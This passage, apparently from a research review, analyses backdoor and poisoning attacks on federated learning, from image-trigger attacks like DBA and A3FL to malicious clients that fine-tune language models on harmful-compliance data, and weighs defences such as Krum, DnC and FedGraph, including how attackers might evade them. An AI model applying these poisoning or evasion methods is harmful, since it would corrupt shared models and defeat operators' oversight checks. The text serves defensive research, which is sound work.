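| CIFAR-10, highest ASR | 70.5% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, lifespan | 263 rounds | 0 rounds |
| FEMNIST, average ASR | 65.2% | 0.2% |

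When Dao and colleagues restored conditions like those of the original experiments, DBA's success rate and lifespan rose again. They conclude that updates for different pieces of the trigger must arrive in the same round to reinforce one another.

Restoring the schedule forces all four attackers among the 100 clients into every round, which also multiplies the number of malicious updates by ten. The recovery could come from the pieces arriving together, from the additional malicious updates, or from both.

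The original DBA comparison set four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the complete trigger, so it changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split. Lian and colleagues separated these effects in 875 training runs by adding the missing case, in which several attackers all use the complete trigger. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between $-16.5$ and $+18.5$ points when both versions were tuned equally. When updates were enlarged, one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. Most of DBA's reported advantage therefore came from the number of poisoned updates.

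They also found that a model trained on pieces doesn't need the whole trigger. The best single piece typically achieved 86 per cent of the full pattern's success rate, compared with 19 per cent for models trained on the complete trigger. This makes it less likely that DBA depends on all the pieces arriving in the same round. The pieces behave more like several weak triggers, each trained by only a share of the malicious updates. Under random sampling, that share may be too small for the model to learn any of them, especially on FEMNIST, where the complete trigger is only 4 by 4 pixels.

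Split triggers can still be harmful. When Lian and colleagues moved the pieces to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one on three datasets, by up to 18.5 points after 100 attack-free rounds. It also survived better when the server used Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Their experiments cover image patches with FedAvg, so they don't show how split triggers behave in text or under other training algorithms.

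Some of DBA's successors need even more attackers. FCBA, for example, gives each incomplete combination of four trigger parts to a different client, which takes 14 malicious clients. After 120 attack-free rounds, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 79.5 per cent. Its designers sample ten of 100 clients per round but don't report how many of the ten are malicious, so comparing FCBA with a four-client attack can't show whether any advantage comes from better trigger pieces or from more malicious clients taking part.

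### Attackers who share one dataset

Neurotoxin (2022) and Chameleon (2023) are designed to make a backdoor last after the attackers leave. Neurotoxin restricts the malicious update to parameters that honest clients hardly change, so later training is less likely to overwrite it. Chameleon trains the model to relate triggered images to ordinary images of similar appearance or label, so that honest training on those images helps preserve the backdoor.

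Dao and colleagues tested Neurotoxin and Chameleon with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, first with all attackers holding the same data and then with each holding its own. The methods' benefit depended on attackers sharing the same data, as they had in the original experiments. When attackers hold different data, each Neurotoxin client selects a different set of quiet parameters and each Chameleon client learns different features, so the malicious updates spread over more of the model and overlap more with what honest clients change.

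The effect of different selections can be large. Suppose each of ten attackers changes only 10 per cent of the parameters. If they all choose the same ones, 90 per cent of the model stays untouched. If their choices are unrelated, they together change

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

of it. Real attackers' choices would overlap to some extent, because they all start from the same global model, so the true figure would lie in between.

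In Dao and colleagues' threat model, compromised clients can collude, share triggers and control every step of local training, so an attacker could easily copy one dataset to all of them. They nonetheless consider separate datasets the natural assumption, which is more plausible if the attacker can only tamper with the examples on each device. Attackers have less control over participation, because the server decides which clients take part in each round. DBA's reliance on synchronised participation is therefore a stronger objection to it than reliance on shared data is to these attacks.

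Neurotoxin's original evaluation differed in other ways. It used the same triggered data for training and testing, so part of the attack's measured success could come from the model memorising particular examples. It also tested an attack that makes the model mistake one chosen class for another, while most other papers test attacks meant to make the model assign inputs from every class to a single target class.

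### Triggers that work before the attack starts

In A3FL and IBA, the attacker uses the current model to search for a trigger that shifts its predictions towards the target class, and repeats the search as training continues. *A3FL* (2023) argues that earlier optimised triggers lost much of their effect because they were fitted to the attacker's local model without accounting for how the global model would change. In IBA, the attacker trains a separate network to generate a faint perturbation for each image.

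IBA and A3FL were the strongest attacks in Dao and colleagues' multi-shot tests on CIFAR-10. IBA's attack success rate was 100 per cent with plain averaging and with every robust rule except RLR, where it was 60.8 per cent. A3FL's rate was 96.9 per cent with plain averaging and 31.9 per cent with Krum, compared with 5.1 per cent for the fixed trigger with Krum.

However, the attack success rate (ASR) overstates the effect of poisoning. On CIFAR-10, it reached up to 60 per cent before the attackers began poisoning their models. The optimised pattern could already fool a clean model, as an adversarial perturbation does (a small change to an input that makes a trained network misclassify it). No aggregation rule can remove that part of the ASR by filtering updates, because the attacker hasn't sent any harmful ones yet. If the ASR is 60 per cent before poisoning and 100 per cent after it, poisoning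 added 40 points. Testers need both numbers to judge a defence against such an attack.

The search also works less well on small grey images, which have fewer values to adjust. On FEMNIST, A3FL reached 60.1 per cent with plain averaging, below the fixed trigger's 65.2 per cent, but IBA still reached 97.6 per cent.

Both attacks also assume a lot about how attackers participate. The attackers have to agree on the current trigger while the attack is running. An IBA client keeps training its generator until its local success rate passes a threshold, so a server that rejects late updates might exclude it. The version of *BackFed* accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 reports that most backdoor attacks take so long to train that a server's deadline could stop them.

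### Errors in attack code

Coding mistakes can also change results. The ICLR version of *BackFed* reports that the official code for several attacks contains mistakes that inflate their measured performance, and the 2025 preprint describes three.

Most of the attacks Dao and colleagues examined add the trigger after normalisation, the step that rescales pixel values before an image enters the network. A real attacker can only change the image itself, so they would have to add the trigger before normalisation. Suppose normalisation subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides by 0.25. A white pixel then goes from 1 to 2. A trigger pixel set to 1 after normalisation corresponds to an original value of 0.75, which is light grey. One set to 3 corresponds to an original value of 1.25, which no image can have.

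A3FL's code limits poisoned inputs to values between $-2$ and 2. Dao and colleagues call this impossible because normalised inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and they report that the attack became significantly weaker after they changed the range. Their reason holds for only one kind of normalisation. With the kind in the example above, valid inputs run from exactly $-2$ to 2. Whether the original range was an error depends on which kind A3FL's code uses, which the preprint doesn't specify.

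The third mistake is in the code for an attack called 3DFed, which includes a version of DeepSight, a defence that inspects updates and filters out clusters that look malicious. This version miscalculates the distances between clusters, so it catches far fewer malicious updates than it should. A test with this code would make 3DFed look better at evading DeepSight than it is.

Researchers often build on published code, so they may reuse a faulty version of an attack or defence for comparison in later papers. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that their code may contain errors.

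### Checking BackFed's own results

*BackFed*'s tables give one value for each combination and don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Some larger differences depend on the benchmark's design choices.

One such choice is the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 for defences that use one, but the preprint doesn't list those defences or give the rate for plain averaging in the main comparison. In a separate experiment with plain averaging, they found that a low rate slowed the attack but made the backdoor last longer, while a high rate made both the attack and the recovery faster.

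The main CIFAR-10 results look like a mixture of two learning rates. With plain averaging, the fixed trigger's ASR was 58.2 per cent and its lifespan 263 rounds. With trimmed mean, the ASR was 82.6 per cent but the lifespan only 20 rounds, and with the median, the ASR peaked at 90.9 per cent and the lifespan was 6 rounds. A low learning rate for plain averaging and a high one for the other two would produce this pattern, because an attacker among ten clients moves the model by a hundredth of its update at a rate of 0.1 and by a tenth at a rate of 1. Trimmed mean's apparent 24-point disadvantage against no defence may therefore have little to do with trimming. The pattern doesn't appear on FEMNIST, where the lifespans with plain averaging and trimmed mean are almost equal, at 48 and 49 rounds. The comparison of trimmed mean with itself under two schedules doesn't depend on the learning rate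 used for plain averaging.

In every round, the detection tests give Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates, which no real server has, and it removes exactly that many. Its precision (the share of removed updates that are malicious) must therefore equal its recall (the share of malicious updates that it removes), and the two match for every attack in the table. Its false alarm rate is zero in rounds without attackers because it then removes no updates.

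Even with this help, Multi-Krum is the best detector on only one of the two datasets. The table gives the precision and recall of three detectors for the fixed trigger under the multi-shot schedule.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, precision | CIFAR-10, recall | FEMNIST, precision | FEMNIST, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
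| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 21.4% |

Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best-performing detector based on CIFAR-10, but their appendix shows DeepSight performing far better on FEMNIST. Good detection doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum removed 82 per cent of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, but the attack success rate was still 100 per cent.

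FLDetector's CIFAR-10 scores are suspicious because they are exactly the same, 40.0 and 20.0 per cent, for all five attacks. A detector that responded to the content of the updates would almost certainly score differently on a fixed patch than on a trigger that changes every round. Perhaps the code flagged the same clients in each run, whatever they sent.

On FEMNIST, FLDetector's precision is about what guessing would produce. With 10 per cent of clients malicious and 30 selected per round, about 10.4 per cent of updates are malicious in rounds that contain any, and FLDetector's precision was between 10.5 and 10.6 per cent for every attack. Random sampling is a likely cause, because it rarely gives FLDetector the previous-round updates it needs. These scores are a good reason not to use FLDetector with random sampling, but they are not evidence of how well it would detect backdoors when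 every client takes part in every round.

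## Millions of phones: results that change with scale

Most of the tests described so far simulate about 100 clients and make 10 or 20 per cent of them malicious. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so 20 per cent of its clients would be 200 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, argued that such tests greatly exaggerate the danger that untargeted poisoning poses to real systems.

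### The 2021 production study

Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by whether they corrupt data or updates, whether they see the current model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations, they consider two plausible:

- A data-poisoning attacker corrupts examples once, before training, and never sees the model. It doesn't have to break into the phone's software, so it might reach 0.1 per cent of clients.
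- A model-poisoning attacker controls the software, sees the model whenever the server selects one of its phones, and writes a new update each time. It might reach 0.01 per cent.

These limits come from surveys and a discussion among experts at a Google workshop, not from counts of compromised phones. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 clients and made 20 to 50 per cent of them malicious.

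The table gives accuracy with plain averaging, as stated in the study's introduction.

| Dataset | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production, but their numbers only partly support this. The results section gives the FEMNIST loss as about 2 points instead of 10 for model poisoning, and 5 instead of 2 for data poisoning. Elsewhere they describe a fall on FEMNIST from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent as significant for a production system, and a 10-point loss would be worse. The CIFAR-10 result can't come from a fixed set of compromised clients, because 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Presumably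 the simulation drew malicious updates at random at that rate.

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, no attack at these shares cost more than about one point on any dataset.

### Why clipping scales and plain averaging doesn't

If a share $p$ of clients is malicious and the server selects $n$ per round, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is about

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

On FEMNIST, with $p = 0.01$ per cent of clients compromised and $n = 50$ selected per round, an attacker is selected in 0.5 per cent of rounds, or two or three out of 500. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this is why plain averaging survives. But they note that production servers may select up to 5,000 clients per round, and then 39 per cent of rounds would include an attacker. Their model-poisoning attack multiplies its update by a huge constant, so with plain averaging a single selected attacker stops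 the model from learning. They observe that selecting more clients makes this attack stronger.

Their measure of accuracy also favours plain averaging, because it records the highest accuracy reached in any round. If an attack destroys the model in round 300, the score from round 299 still counts. At 0.01 per cent, the first malicious update on FEMNIST would arrive around round 200 on average, after much of the learning is done. The measure suits an operator who tests every round's model on clean data and keeps the best one, but not an operator who releases the last model.

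The result for norm clipping has a better foundation. If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious, and the server weights clients equally and clips updates at length $L$, malicious clients shift the average by at most $pL$ per round in expectation, however many clients the server selects. Over $T$ rounds, the expected total is at most $TpL$. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 10,000 rounds as the upper end of the typical range. With that many rounds and $p = 0.01$ per cent, the bound is $L$, the maximum length of a single clipped update.

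Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, where the bound is five full updates. Norm clipping lost less than 5 points, while Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost nothing. But those two defences use the number of malicious clients in the round, which a real server doesn't know. Multi-Krum also compares every pair of updates, or 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 clients, whereas clipping measures each update once.

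Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was enough to defend against data poisoning. In the main tests, a malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest one held about 20 on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. Even when malicious clients used up to 1,000 times as many examples as the average honest client, the effect on these datasets was negligible when at most 1 per cent of clients were malicious. The phone's own training program can enforce the limit, because a data-poisoning attacker hasn't broken into it.

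None of this covers backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time.

### A test with 342,477 clients

Khan and colleagues, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, tried a much larger population in 2025. They trained a small language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, treating each of 342,477 users as a client. The server selected 50 users per round for 1,500 rounds, so fewer than a quarter of them could ever take part.

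The attack by Fang and colleagues significantly damaged plain averaging when 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues round the population to 300,000 and put this share at 60,000 devices (the full count gives about 68,500), which they consider impractical to control. The attack had no effect at low shares, but Khan and colleagues give the threshold as 5 per cent in one sentence and 2 per cent in another. The lower figure is safer to rely on, and it still amounts to about 6,850 devices.

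Plain averaging probably survived here because the attack by Fang and colleagues limits the size of its updates to get past rules such as trimmed mean, even though no such rule was in use. In the 2021 tests, one oversized update was enough to ruin a plain average. Sampling doesn't explain the result, because with 2 per cent of clients malicious, 64 per cent of rounds include an attacker, and the server receives about 1,500 malicious updates in all.

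The server's use of the Adam optimiser may also have helped. Adam divides each parameter's change by a running measure of how large its recent changes were, so a single huge update can't move the model very far, although it can slow later learning.

Khan and colleagues contrast their result with the 2021 study, where plain averaging lost accuracy even at 0.01 per cent, and recommend datasets made for federated learning. But the two studies also used different attacks, which could explain the contrast just as well as the dataset.

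### What the platforms include

In a March 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues examine the gap between research and practice by looking at software. They list nine industry platforms, all of which offer FedAvg.

| Platform | Organisation | For real deployments | Secure aggregation | Defence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | No | No | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | No | No | None |
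| FATE | WeBank | Yes | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Yes | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore Federated | Huawei | Yes | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Yes | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Yes | No | None |
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | Yes | No | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Yes | Yes | None |

Only two of the nine toolkits include a robust rule, and both include Krum. In the 2021 study, Krum reached 46.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, compared with 86.6 per cent for both plain averaging and norm clipping. An operator who switched on Krum for a phone system could therefore lose more accuracy to the defence than to a plausible attack. However, a company may add its own checks when it deploys a toolkit, and the table does not cover those.

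### "Ideal" and "practical" backdoors

Chen and colleagues also built a test framework, TFLlib, and used it to compare backdoor attacks under two sets of conditions. Under the "ideal" conditions, clients hold i.i.d. data (except on FEMNIST), have equal hardware and never lose their connection. Under the "practical" conditions, the data follow a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.9$, slower devices train for fewer passes, and some uploads fail. Between 1 and 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server uses plain averaging. The six datasets cover images, text and tabular data.

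Under ideal conditions, several attacks nearly always succeeded on many datasets. Under practical conditions, results depended on the data. On hospital records from Texas, an attack that uses unusual inputs as its trigger remained effective, while DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement did much worse. On shopping records, DBA succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there too, which an operator would notice. On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still succeeded often.

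Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how rarely attackers participate. But according to their stated settings, the two conditions differ only in the clients' data, hardware and connections, and the server selects clients at random in both. If so, the comparison measures the effect of client heterogeneity, not of how often attackers participate.

The poor results for model replacement are also hard to interpret, because the attack works by enlarging its updates and their threat model rules that out. They argue that enlargement harms ordinary accuracy and that a server without secure aggregation could spot it, but according to their own table, most platforms have no check for it.

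TFLlib also implements untargeted attacks, but the preprint omits those results because they are incomplete. The evidence for its claim that idealised tests overstate poisoning risk therefore comes from backdoor attacks.

### Two sampling calculations

Chen and colleagues support their argument with two calculations for a server that selects 10 of 100 clients per round. The first gave the earlier figure of about 70 malicious clients to have at least four in a round with 99 per cent probability. The exact number they state, 71, would be right if the server could draw the same client twice. For ten different clients, $K$ of the 100 being malicious, the probability is

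$$P(X \ge 4) = \sum_{j=4}^{10} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{100-K}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

and it first exceeds 99 per cent at $K = 69$.

The choice of 99 per cent matters much more than this correction. An attacker needs near-certainty only if it must attack in one particular round, and far fewer clients are enough if any round will do. The last column assumes 2,000 rounds, as in TFLlib's image tests.

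| Malicious clients among 100 | Chance of at least four in a round | Expected number of such rounds in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 16 |
| 20 | 11% | 219 |
| 40 | 63% | 1,252 |
| 69 | 99.1% | 1,982 |

Ten malicious clients can't attack four at a time on a fixed schedule, but they can expect 16 opportunities.

In the second calculation, an attack must last five consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues put the chance at $0.1^5$, or 0.001 per cent, and call it "almost impossible". This is the chance that the server selects one given client five times running. With 10 malicious clients, the chance that it selects at least one of them in each of five rounds is

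$$\left(1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\right)^5 \approx 0.67^5 \approx 13\%$$

Over 2,000 rounds, such runs would happen many times.

Their conclusion applies better to phones than to their own simulation. If 0.01 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server selects 50 clients per round, the chance that each of five given consecutive rounds includes at least one attacker is about 3 in a trillion. If the server selects 5,000 per round, the chance is about 1 per cent.

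### The price of a malicious client

The share of clients an attacker could plausibly control depends on what each one costs. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to get phones: buy them for about $25 each and take over their software, rent an undetected botnet, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker must also evade anti-malware tools and Google's device checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could earn more from stolen passwords or ransomware than from attacking the model. An insider who could reach a tenth of all clients would probably control the server as well.

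At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones costs $2.5 million before any engineering. But a fixed budget buys a larger share of a smaller system. An attacker with $100,000 could buy and enrol 4,000 phones, which would make up 0.0004 per cent of a federation that already had a billion clients, 0.4 per cent of one with a million, and 29 per cent of one with 10,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues count anything from a few thousand clients upwards as cross-device, so no single percentage can be the practical limit for all cross-device systems.

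An attacker may not need real phones. In *MPAF* (2022), Cao and Gong point out that free Android emulators let an attacker run many fake clients on one computer and fully control each one. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not consider fake clients because they assume that production systems can block them. They argue that a provider that can't block them should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning.

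Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, accept this for Gboard and Siri but not for applications built on third-party software. They also test a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses the synthetic images to compute harmful updates for many fake clients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10 per cent. The aggregation rule is the median, there are 1,000 original clients, and 20 per cent of the final population is malicious.

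| Attacker | Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake only | 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised only | 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The hybrid attacker does almost as much damage as the one with 200 compromised clients, for at most a fortieth of the price. To estimate the prices, however, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target application, and they don't count engineers' time. They have cameras and routers in mind, which are easier to hijack than phones.

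At the same $1 each, enough fake clients to make up 20 per cent of the Stack Overflow federation would cost about $86,000. An attacker could therefore fake the 60,000 devices that Khan and colleagues call impractical, unless the server can tell real clients from fake ones.

Norm clipping isn't enough when 10 per cent of clients are malicious. With the stricter of two clipping lengths, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 42 and 53 per cent, depending on the attacker. This is consistent with the 2021 results, because 10 per cent is 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning.

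### Small federations and rare failures

In a cross-silo federation, the smallest possible malicious share is one member. If five banks train a model together, that is 20 per cent, a share that looks unrealistic for phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that banks and hospitals have contracts and professional software staff, and that model poisoning requires an attacker to stay inside a member's systems for a long time. In this setting, they therefore tested only data poisoning by the members' customers or patients, which did no harm even with plain averaging.

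Their reply addresses the likelihood of an attack but not the damage it would do. If each of 20 hospitals independently had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised during training, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one was compromised. Contracts may make the true figure far lower, but an operator who judges it too high still needs to know how the defence performs when one of the 20 hospitals is malicious.

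Rare failures can also disappear from averages. Mozaffari and colleagues report the median of five runs, which stays high even if two of them fail. An attack that ruins one run in ten has a 59 per cent chance of ruining none of the five. This matters most when the share of malicious clients is low, because a few chance selections then decide the outcome. In the 2021 FEMNIST test, the server would receive an average of 2.5 malicious updates over the whole of training, and about 8 per cent of runs would have none.

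### Practical for which system?

The expected number of malicious updates, $pnT$, allows a direct comparison of the three "practical" tests. The last row is a hypothetical deployment at the upper end of the typical range given in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

| Setting | Clients per round | Rounds | Malicious share | Expected malicious updates | Rounds with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
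| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 50 | 500 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, Stack Overflow | 50 | 1,500 | 2% | 1,500 | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,000 | 1% | 200 | 10% |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 67% |
| Large phone system | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% |

Each of these settings is one configuration, and they reflect different assumptions about what is practical. The lowest malicious share that TFLlib can simulate with 100 clients is 1 per cent, 100 times the 2021 limit for model poisoning. The 2021 FEMNIST test uses the fewest clients per round and the fewest rounds in the typical range, which helps plain averaging.

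The tests support the claim that untargeted attacks do little harm to a large system that clips updates and keeps out fake clients, because the bound $TpL$ doesn't depend on how many clients the server selects. Such a system still shouldn't rely on a plain average without clipping, since a single oversized update can ruin it. For a federation of a few thousand clients with weak identity checks, the older tests with 10 or 20 per cent malicious clients may be more realistic than any test described as practical.

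## Language models fine-tuned by many parties

Few phones can train a model with seven billion parameters, so the clients in federated fine-tuning of large language models would usually be organisations rather than phone users. They start from a model that already handles general text and adapt it with their own examples of instructions and answers. Researchers developed most of the older defences on small image classifiers, and testing them in this setting shows whether their results carry over.

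### Adapters, short training and free text

Clients usually leave the original weights alone and train an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,144 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

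Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, point out that clients send $A$ and $B$ separately, although only their product changes the model, and that the server never checks the product. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately can distort the result even without an attacker. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, one client sends 1 and 1, and another sends $-1$ and $-1$. Each client's product is 1, so the weight should rise by 1, but $A$ and $B$ both average to zero and the model doesn't change. A rule that compares the submitted values would also treat the two clients as opposites. Clients that start from the same adapter are less likely to diverge this far, so the starting values matter as well as the rank.

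Training is short, typically 10 to 100 rounds. Harm is also harder to measure, because a free-text answer has no single correct label. Some researchers use perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In *FedLNS* (2026), raising the share of malicious clients from 0 to 40 per cent increased perplexity by 28 per cent with plain averaging, 15 per cent with FLAME and 36 per cent with trimmed mean. But a fluent model with low perplexity can still give dangerous answers, so other studies count how often the model complies with harmful requests.

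### An attack with unsafe training data

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) gave three of ten clients harmful requests paired with answers that comply. These clients trained as instructed. The other seven held ordinary chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. Each client had 500 examples, and the server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. The model was Llama 2 7B, with rank-32 adapters.

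The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that each of two automatic judges rated safe. "Rule" checks for fixed phrases, while MD-Judge is a language model that assesses the request and the answer together. The attackers' data came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

| Server's method | LMSYS-Chat, Rule | LMSYS-Chat, MD-Judge | WildChat, Rule | WildChat, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
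| Plain average, no attack | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 43.3 |
| Plain average | 49.8 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 12.3 |
| Median | 48.7 | 23.9 | 41.4 | 10.6 |
| Krum | 55.4 | 27.9 | 40.0 | 9.4 |
| DnC | 56.0 | 25.4 | 41.2 | 7.1 |
| Remedy with an existing dataset | 68.7 | 44.2 | 57.3 | 17.5 |
| Remedy with another model's data | 77.3 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Remedy with the model's own data | 62.7 | 72.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 |

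The older rules barely help here, but how they compare depends on the judge. On LMSYS-Chat, Rule rates DnC the best of them, while MD-Judge rates it slightly worse than no defence. The two judges' scores also differ by 36 points on the unattacked WildChat model.

Ye and colleagues state in their abstract that existing defences improve safety by at most 4 per cent. But their results show a larger gain for DnC, which raises the Rule score from 30.6 to 45.6 per cent with WildChat and attack data written by a language model.

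They attribute the weak results to similarities between honest and unsafe conversations. Both train the model to follow an instruction and answer in detail, so the resulting updates point in similar directions. In a test with ten clients holding five different datasets, the attackers' updates did not form a visible group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

The test design may also explain this. With only three updates per round, Krum's condition doesn't allow any attackers. If the server draws three clients from ten, three of them malicious, 71 per cent of rounds include an attacker and 18 per cent have a malicious majority. A rule that only compares updates is unlikely to work in those rounds, whatever the model. Ye and colleagues also ran tests with 50 and 100 clients, where Krum and DnC gained at most 6 points on MD-Judge, but they don't give the number of clients per round.

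Their remedy is to train the adapter further after the last round, rather than to inspect updates. The server runs another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some of them ordinary questions with helpful answers and the rest harmful requests with safe answers. It can take these examples from an existing dataset, or have another language model or the federated model itself write them.

When the remedy uses another model's data, the MD-Judge score on WildChat rises from 12.3 to 82.1 per cent, far above the 43.3 per cent without an attack. Much of that gain comes from ordinary safety training rather than from undoing the attack. When Ye and colleagues applied the same remedy to the unattacked WildChat model, its score rose to 74.6 per cent. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much of the attack's effect the remedy removed, though an operator who wants a safe model may not mind the difference.

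In the tests with machine-written attack data, the safe and unsafe examples used the same generated questions, which gave the remedy an unusual advantage. It did about as well against BeaverTails data, so it doesn't seem to depend on the shared questions.

### The same attack on other base models

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with two newer models and rank-8 adapters. It again used ten clients, three of them malicious, with three clients participating in each round. The table shows MD-Judge's scores for LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, with Ye and colleagues' Llama 2 results for comparison.

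| Server's method | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.2 | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| Plain average | 26.0 | 14.8 | 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 11.4 | 43.5 |
| Krum (Llama 2) or Multi-Krum | 27.9 | 20.6 | 59.0 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 16.9 | 67.1 |

On Qwen, DnC recovers 44 per cent of the safety that the attack removed. Across the four pairings of honest and malicious data, the best older rule gains 23 to 38 points on Qwen and at most 6 on Llama 3.1. The last two columns differ only in the base model, so the choice of model alone can determine whether an older defence looks useful.

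Tao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that traditional statistical defences fail when clients train adapters. Their main comparison uses Llama 3.1, and they report the Qwen results for older rules in an appendix. A team that had tested only Qwen would probably have called DnC a partial success.

Their own defence is a linear classifier trained to recognise malicious adapter updates from labelled examples before federated training begins. In its strongest version, each client also trains a second adapter, which the classifier inspects but the server never adds to the model. This version scores 77.1 per cent on Llama 3.1 and 96.9 per cent on Qwen in the same test. Two simpler versions score 58.5 and 56.7 per cent on Qwen, below DnC.

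The classifier is trained on different examples from the same four datasets that supply the clients, so the tests measure how well it recognises a familiar kind of attack. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier needs clients to start from the same adapter as in its training, transfers poorly between base models and becomes less reliable over many rounds. The second adapter avoids this decline over rounds, but the client trains it, so the check relies on malicious clients using the same data for both adapters.

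### Can a server recognise malicious updates?

Tao and colleagues report that malicious and honest updates are separable, while Ye and colleagues found them indistinguishable. Both findings can be right, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can use a direction that barely affects the overall similarity between updates.

Suppose every update has a shared part of length 1, random differences of length 2 spread over 10,000 parameters, and a component in one direction of +0.1 for attackers and -0.1 for honest clients. The cosine similarity is then about 0.202 between clients of the same kind and 0.198 between clients of different kinds. Each value varies by about 0.01 by chance, so comparing pairs of updates does not distinguish the groups. Along that direction, though, the groups are 0.2 apart and the random differences are about 0.02. A server that has seen labelled examples can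 find the direction, at least until training or a new base model changes it.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a third claim, that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. They tested their defence against backdoor attacks, in which the attackers share a hidden goal. The defence builds a graph that links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, then removes clients whose positions in the graph differ from the majority's.

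Four of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. In one set of tests on Llama 2, FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of the attackers and wrongly removed 2.3 per cent of the honest clients. FLAME caught about 19 per cent of the attackers (the paper states 16, but its five results average 19) and removed half the honest clients. FreqFed, which groups updates by their low-frequency components, did about the same. After either FLAME's or FreqFed's removals, just over 50 per cent of the remaining clients are malicious, up from 40 per cent.

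Similarity among attackers could cause this failure. If four attackers send similar updates and six honest clients don't, a filter that keeps the tightest group of six will keep every attacker and only two honest clients. But none of the five attacks Chen and colleagues tested was designed to make the attackers' updates differ from one another, which an attacker who knew about FedGraph would probably try.

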